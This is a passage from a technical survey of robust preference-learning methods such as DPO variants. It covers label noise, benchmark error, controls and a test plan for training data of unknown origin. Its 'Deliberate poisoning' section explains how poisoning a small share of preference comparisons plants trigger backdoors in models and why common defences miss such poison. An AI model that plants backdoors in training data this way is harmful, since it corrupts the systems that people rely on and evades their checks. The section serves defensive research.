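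Flips that depend on the item can match a method's assumptions too closely. FA-DPO predicts errors from features such as response length, so it should do best when researchers use those same features to decide which labels to flip. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, tested their method's category for ties by replacing up to 30% of UltraFeedback's pairs with pairs whose responses had equal scores. As the share of ties rose, PLC-DPO's lead over DPO grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. At the highest share, its win rate was 68.5%, compared with 51.6% for RE-PO, which has no category for ties. The experiment is a fair test of how well a method handles ties, but it provides little evidence of how well it handles reversed labels.

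Naturally conflicting data avoid this problem, but without known correct labels researchers can't count the errors a method has found. They can still check whether its behaviour follows human disagreement. On MultiPref, PLC-DPO's average weight on "tied" was 0.081 for pairs on which annotators were unanimous, 0.090 for pairs on which they were divided and 0.100 for pairs that most of them called ties. The weights rise in the expected order, but the differences are small. A convincing study would use injected errors to test whether the method finds them and natural conflict to test whether it still helps when nobody designed the errors.

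### When the test labels are wrong

Flipping only the training labels leaves the test set as good as the original data, which may not be very good. *PORT* (2026) cites estimates that 20% to 40% of labels in common preference datasets are errors, though some of these may be honest disagreement. If a share $e$ of the test labels is wrong, a model with true accuracy $a$ scores

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)\,a.$$

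At $e = 0.2$, a real accuracy gain from 80% to 90% appears as 68% to 74%, and a perfect model scores only 80%. At $e = 0.4$, the same gain appears as 56% to 58%. A developer who knows $e$ can recover the true accuracy by subtracting $e$ from the score and dividing by $1-2e$, but the division magnifies sampling error.

With 1,000 test pairs and 75% accuracy, the 95% interval is about 2.7 points either way, which is already large compared with the gains in many papers. Comparing two models on the same pairs requires fewer pairs than testing them on separate sets, because only the pairs on which they disagree affect the measured difference. In the earlier calculation for two models that disagree on a fifth of comparisons, 150 correctly labelled pairs were enough to detect a 10-point difference. With 20% of the test labels wrong, it takes about 430 pairs, and with 40% wrong, about 3,900.

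The formula assumes that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes in the test labels, but they are often related because researchers usually split one dataset into training and test sets. Suppose annotators wrongly choose the longer answer on 20% of comparisons. A model that learns this habit perfectly is right 80% of the time but scores 100% on the test set, while a model that is always right scores 80%. No correction for $e$ would reveal the problem, so the test labels have to come from people who don't share the habit.

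Test prompts can also leak into training, as some of RewardBench's did into the Skywork preference data. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor in which about 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased messages from real users. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it, though much of that drop could come from the format, since most questions have one right answer among four instead of two. Scores on the two benchmarks also matched less closely for other groups' reward models than for those the team trained itself. This is better evidence of a problem, which may be that some developers tuned their models to the first benchmark.

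### From pair accuracy to the trained policy

Calibration measures whether a model's predicted probabilities are right, which accuracy on pairs does not capture. If a model is well calibrated, responses it gives a 70% chance of winning do win 70% of the time. Wrong test labels distort this measure too. If 20% of labels are wrong, responses that a model correctly gives a 90% chance of winning will win only 74% of the time, and the model will look overconfident. RewardBench 2 has a related test with questions that have several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should prefer any right answer to any wrong one by more than it prefers one right answer to another.

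Best-of-$n$ selection uses the reward model without training a policy. A language model writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks one. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for this, whatever language model writes the responses. Imperfect reward models also tend to choose better when they are more accurate. Malik's team used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses on seven tests, and the results had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores.

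The link is much weaker once a policy trains on the reward. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy averaged 54.1 over nine tests before training.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built from the policy's own model family, trained on similar prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
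| Three like these but trained on flipped labels | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Two from the same family, trained on other prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three built from a different model | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

In the top row, a 19-point gap on the benchmark made almost no difference to the policy. The flipped labels made the policy much worse, so policy training reveals severe conflict but may hide moderate conflict. The reward models with the highest benchmark scores hardly improved the policy. The likely reason is a mismatch between those reward models and the policy, since the team found the same pattern with other benchmarks and with a second setting of the KL penalty. These results come from only one policy model, and a different one might respond more to the quality of the reward.

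Pair accuracy doesn't measure everything reinforcement learning depends on. If a reward model ranks every pair correctly but gives all the responses nearly equal scores, the policy has little to learn from. Random label noise shrinks the margins this way without changing the ranking, so it can affect the policy more than it affects accuracy. Training also pushes the policy toward high scores, and Liu and colleagues warn in their statistical survey that the policy may exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving. A test set of ordinary responses may contain no examples of those weaknesses.

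The evidence is weaker still for personal preferences. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best of three benchmarks had a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results. All the reported rank correlations are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that they were calculated from only six reward models. With so few models, chance could easily produce correlations of this size.

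### Controls

Robust methods often do worse than plain training when the labels are correct, so a study should include a run with no added errors. In Luo and colleagues' simulations, the relative error on unflipped data was 0.162 for plain DPO, 0.178 for RW-DPO and 0.445 for rDPO, which assumed that some labels were flipped. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), plain DPO scored 55.0 on a public-health task without added noise, while the paper's own method, DPO-PRO, scored 35.3. DPO-PRO overtook plain DPO as the noise increased. On UltraFeedback, *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) found that versions of DPO-PRO did slightly worse than the baselines at a noise level of 0.3 and better at 0.6. If 0.6 means that 60% of the labels were reversed, plain training would learn the wrong ranking, and a cautious method could do better simply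 by learning less.

Two other runs need no special method, one that gives every source equal weight and one that drops the suspect source. If a method beats equal weights but ties with dropping the source, it has only learned to ignore that source, which the developer could have done without the method. For methods that use source names, it also helps to shuffle the names among the comparisons and train again. If the gain remains, it doesn't come from knowing which source gave each label.

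All the runs should have the same number of training steps and the same tuning effort. In Luo's tests, RW-DPO's average win rate was 39.3% after one pass through the data and 54.1% after two, so a method could seem better because it trained for longer. Larger margins might also explain some of the gain from robust methods. Cho and colleagues tested this with a version of DPO that only rescaled the margins. It averaged 51.2% against plain DPO over four tests, compared with 59.0% for PLC-DPO, so larger margins explain little of the gain in that case.

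Tests need several random seeds because results vary between runs. In Luo's language-model experiments, the standard deviation over three seeds ranged from 0.2 to 2.9 points. Cho's main results come from single runs, although the team repeated some with three seeds. Their noise test used the Vicuna question set, which has only 80 prompts, so a win rate near 50% is uncertain by about 11 points either way. ROPO's win rate on that set rose from 55.6% with 5% of labels flipped to 65.0% with 20% flipped. This rise is more likely to be due to chance than to a benefit of wrong labels.

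A study should also keep one source out of training, tuning and the choice of settings. A method that improves predictions only for the sources it has seen may have learned patterns specific to those sources rather than what people generally prefer.

### Comparisons on common data

Few papers compare many robust methods on several datasets. Cho and colleagues trained models with six, including their own, on four datasets with fixed settings. They measured each method's win rate against plain DPO on the same data, so 50% is a tie. Each method has 57 results, one for each combination of dataset, model and test, and 21 of them come from UltraFeedback.

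| Method | Average on UltraFeedback | Average of all 57 | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 60.7% | 60.5% | 41.2% |
| rDPO | at most 50.2% | 55.5% | 36.9% |
| Dr.DPO | at most 50.2% | 50.3% | 37.6% |
| γ-PO | at most 50.2% | 49.7% | 42.5% |
| RE-PO | at most 50.2% | 49.2% | 36.5% |
| ROPO | 59.6% | 46.7% | 12.7% |

The averages imply that ROPO scored about 39% on the other three datasets and rDPO at least 58%. A developer who chose between them on UltraFeedback alone would have picked the one that did worse on the other three. RE-PO gained 3 to 7 points over DPO in its own paper's main tests but averaged slightly below DPO here. Cho's team had more reason to find good settings for PLC-DPO than for the other methods, so the comparison isn't independent. The differences among the other five methods are more believable because the team had no stake in them.

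Luo and colleagues independently tested PLC-DPO and confirmed that it resists random label flips, but found that its corrections were spread almost evenly across flipped and unflipped labels. Cho and colleagues, however, report that with 20% of labels corrupted, PLC-DPO gave a flipped label a higher weight for reversal than an unflipped one 73% of the time. The two teams used different measures and possibly different models, so both findings may be right.

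Most of these win rates depend on a single judge, a Skywork reward model. Cho's team also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge some of the same tests. On the Vicuna test, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PLC-DPO beat its DPO counterpart 76.9% of the time according to the reward model and 61.3% according to Claude. PLC-DPO still came first among the five methods that Claude judged, but its lead over ROPO on AlpacaEval 2 shrank from 2.4 points to a quarter of a point. The order of the methods is therefore more reliable than the size of a win rate from one automatic judge, though the order is not very reliable either when scores are close.

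### Deliberate poisoning

An attacker can choose which labels to corrupt, so good results on random flips don't show that a method can resist deliberate poisoning. *SAFER* (2025) summarises two such attacks. In one, poisoning only 0.5% of the comparisons gave DPO-trained models a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. In the other, flipping 0.3% of the labels was enough to manipulate the model and get past conventional defences.

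The damage can be narrow. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes RankPoison, an attack that made models write noticeably longer answers without much harm to their behaviour on prompts it didn't target. The paper also reports that in PoisonBench, a benchmark for such attacks, the effect was log-linear in the share of poisoned data. If this means each doubling of the share adds about the same damage, going from 0.5% to 1% does about as much harm as going from 5% to 10%.

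Other work suggests that poisoning is harder than this. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues in which misleading the model may require adding many comparisons. The results are compatible if the attackers have different goals. To overturn an 80% majority for X among 100 ordinary comparisons, an attacker has to add more than 60 for Y, which is over a third of the combined data. But a rare trigger may not appear in any honest comparisons, in which case the model learns about it only from the poisoned ones, even if there are just a few hundred.

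For the same reason, the corrections in earlier sections offer little protection. No honest label contradicts the poisoned ones, so no single poisoned label looks suspicious. A source that is honest on 99% of its comparisons gets a high reliability estimate, so its poisoned 1% is trusted as much as the rest. Proposed defences such as COBRA and fDPO filter the data with heuristics or ensembles of models, and they have the same difficulty when the poisoned labels are consistent with one another. Average accuracy wouldn't reveal the attack either. Even if the model fails on every affected prompt, an attack on 0.5% of prompts lowers accuracy by at most half a percentage point, well within the sampling error of a 1,000-pair test.

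Avoiding preference labels where possible is the defence with the clearest argument behind it. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning with rule-based checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, gives an attacker no labels to corrupt. This holds when one trusted organisation runs the training, but researchers have poisoned such training when untrusted computers generated the responses. Rule-based checks also cannot judge whether a poem is good or a refusal is tactful.

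The items recorded in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) make a useful checklist for judging a new attack or defence. They include the share of data poisoned, the attack's success rate, the model's ordinary performance before and after, and whether a person or an algorithm could detect the poison.

### A test plan for three sources

Suppose a developer has 20,000 comparisons from in-house annotators (A), 20,000 from platform users (B) and 20,000 from a purchased dataset of unknown origin (C). The developer decides in advance to use C only if adding it raises true accuracy by at least 3 points over training on A and B alone.

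The test set needs prompts from the intended use that appear in none of the three sources, and annotators who worked on none of them. It should include responses from the policy's own model family, since the policy will train on rewards for its own responses. To estimate the error rate of the labels, two people independently label 500 of the response pairs. If they agree on 82%, each is wrong about 10% of the time, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. This calculation treats every disagreement as an error, so the developer should first set aside pairs where the choice is a matter of taste. At that error rate, if one reward model is 3 points more accurate than another, the measured difference is 2.4 points. Detecting it takes about 2,700 pairs with one label each, if the two models disagree on a fifth of them. Having three people vote on every pair would cut the error rate to about 3%, but reaching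 the same precision would take nearly 6,000 labels.

Every run gets the same number of training steps and five seeds, and the developer tunes the settings on a separate set of comparisons. Suppose the averages come out like this:

| Training data | Method | Score | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Equal weights | 68.0% | 72.5% |
| A and B | Source weighting | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| A, B and C | Equal weights | 66.4% | 70.5% |
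| A, B and C | Source weighting | 70.4% | 75.5% |
| A, B and C, names shuffled | Source weighting | 66.8% | 71.0% |
| C only | Equal weights | 42.0% | 40.0% |

Adding C lowers the score by 2 points with equal weighting but raises it by 3 points with source weighting. The gain disappears when the source names are shuffled, so it depends on knowing which comparisons came from C. Without C, source weighting lowers the score by only half a point. The model trained on C alone is right less often than chance, so C probably contains many reversed labels.

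Before relying on that explanation, the developer should run a test with a known answer. They can split B in half, reverse the labels in one half and give that half a new source name. Source weighting on A and the two halves should detect the reversal and come close to the 72.5% from the original data. It's also worth training on A and C and testing on B. If adding C improves on A alone there too, the benefit isn't limited to predicting the new annotators' tastes.

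People with access to the facts should then review a few hundred of C's comparisons. If they find swapped "chosen" and "rejected" columns in part of the file, the developer can repair those rows and may not need a special method. If C's annotators sincerely want something else, inverting their labels would be a mistake even though it raises the score.

The last stage is to train policies with the reward models from the first and fourth rows, using several seeds for each, and have people compare the policies' answers without knowing which policy wrote them. About 800 prompts are enough to detect a 55% win rate. The developer should also report results separately for each topic, each user group and safety prompts, and check C for rare phrases that always have the same kind of label. Given the PPO results above, a 3-point gain in accuracy may well make no visible difference to the policy. If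 the two policies tie, it's better to leave C out, because a dataset of unknown origin could contain a trigger that none of these tests would find.
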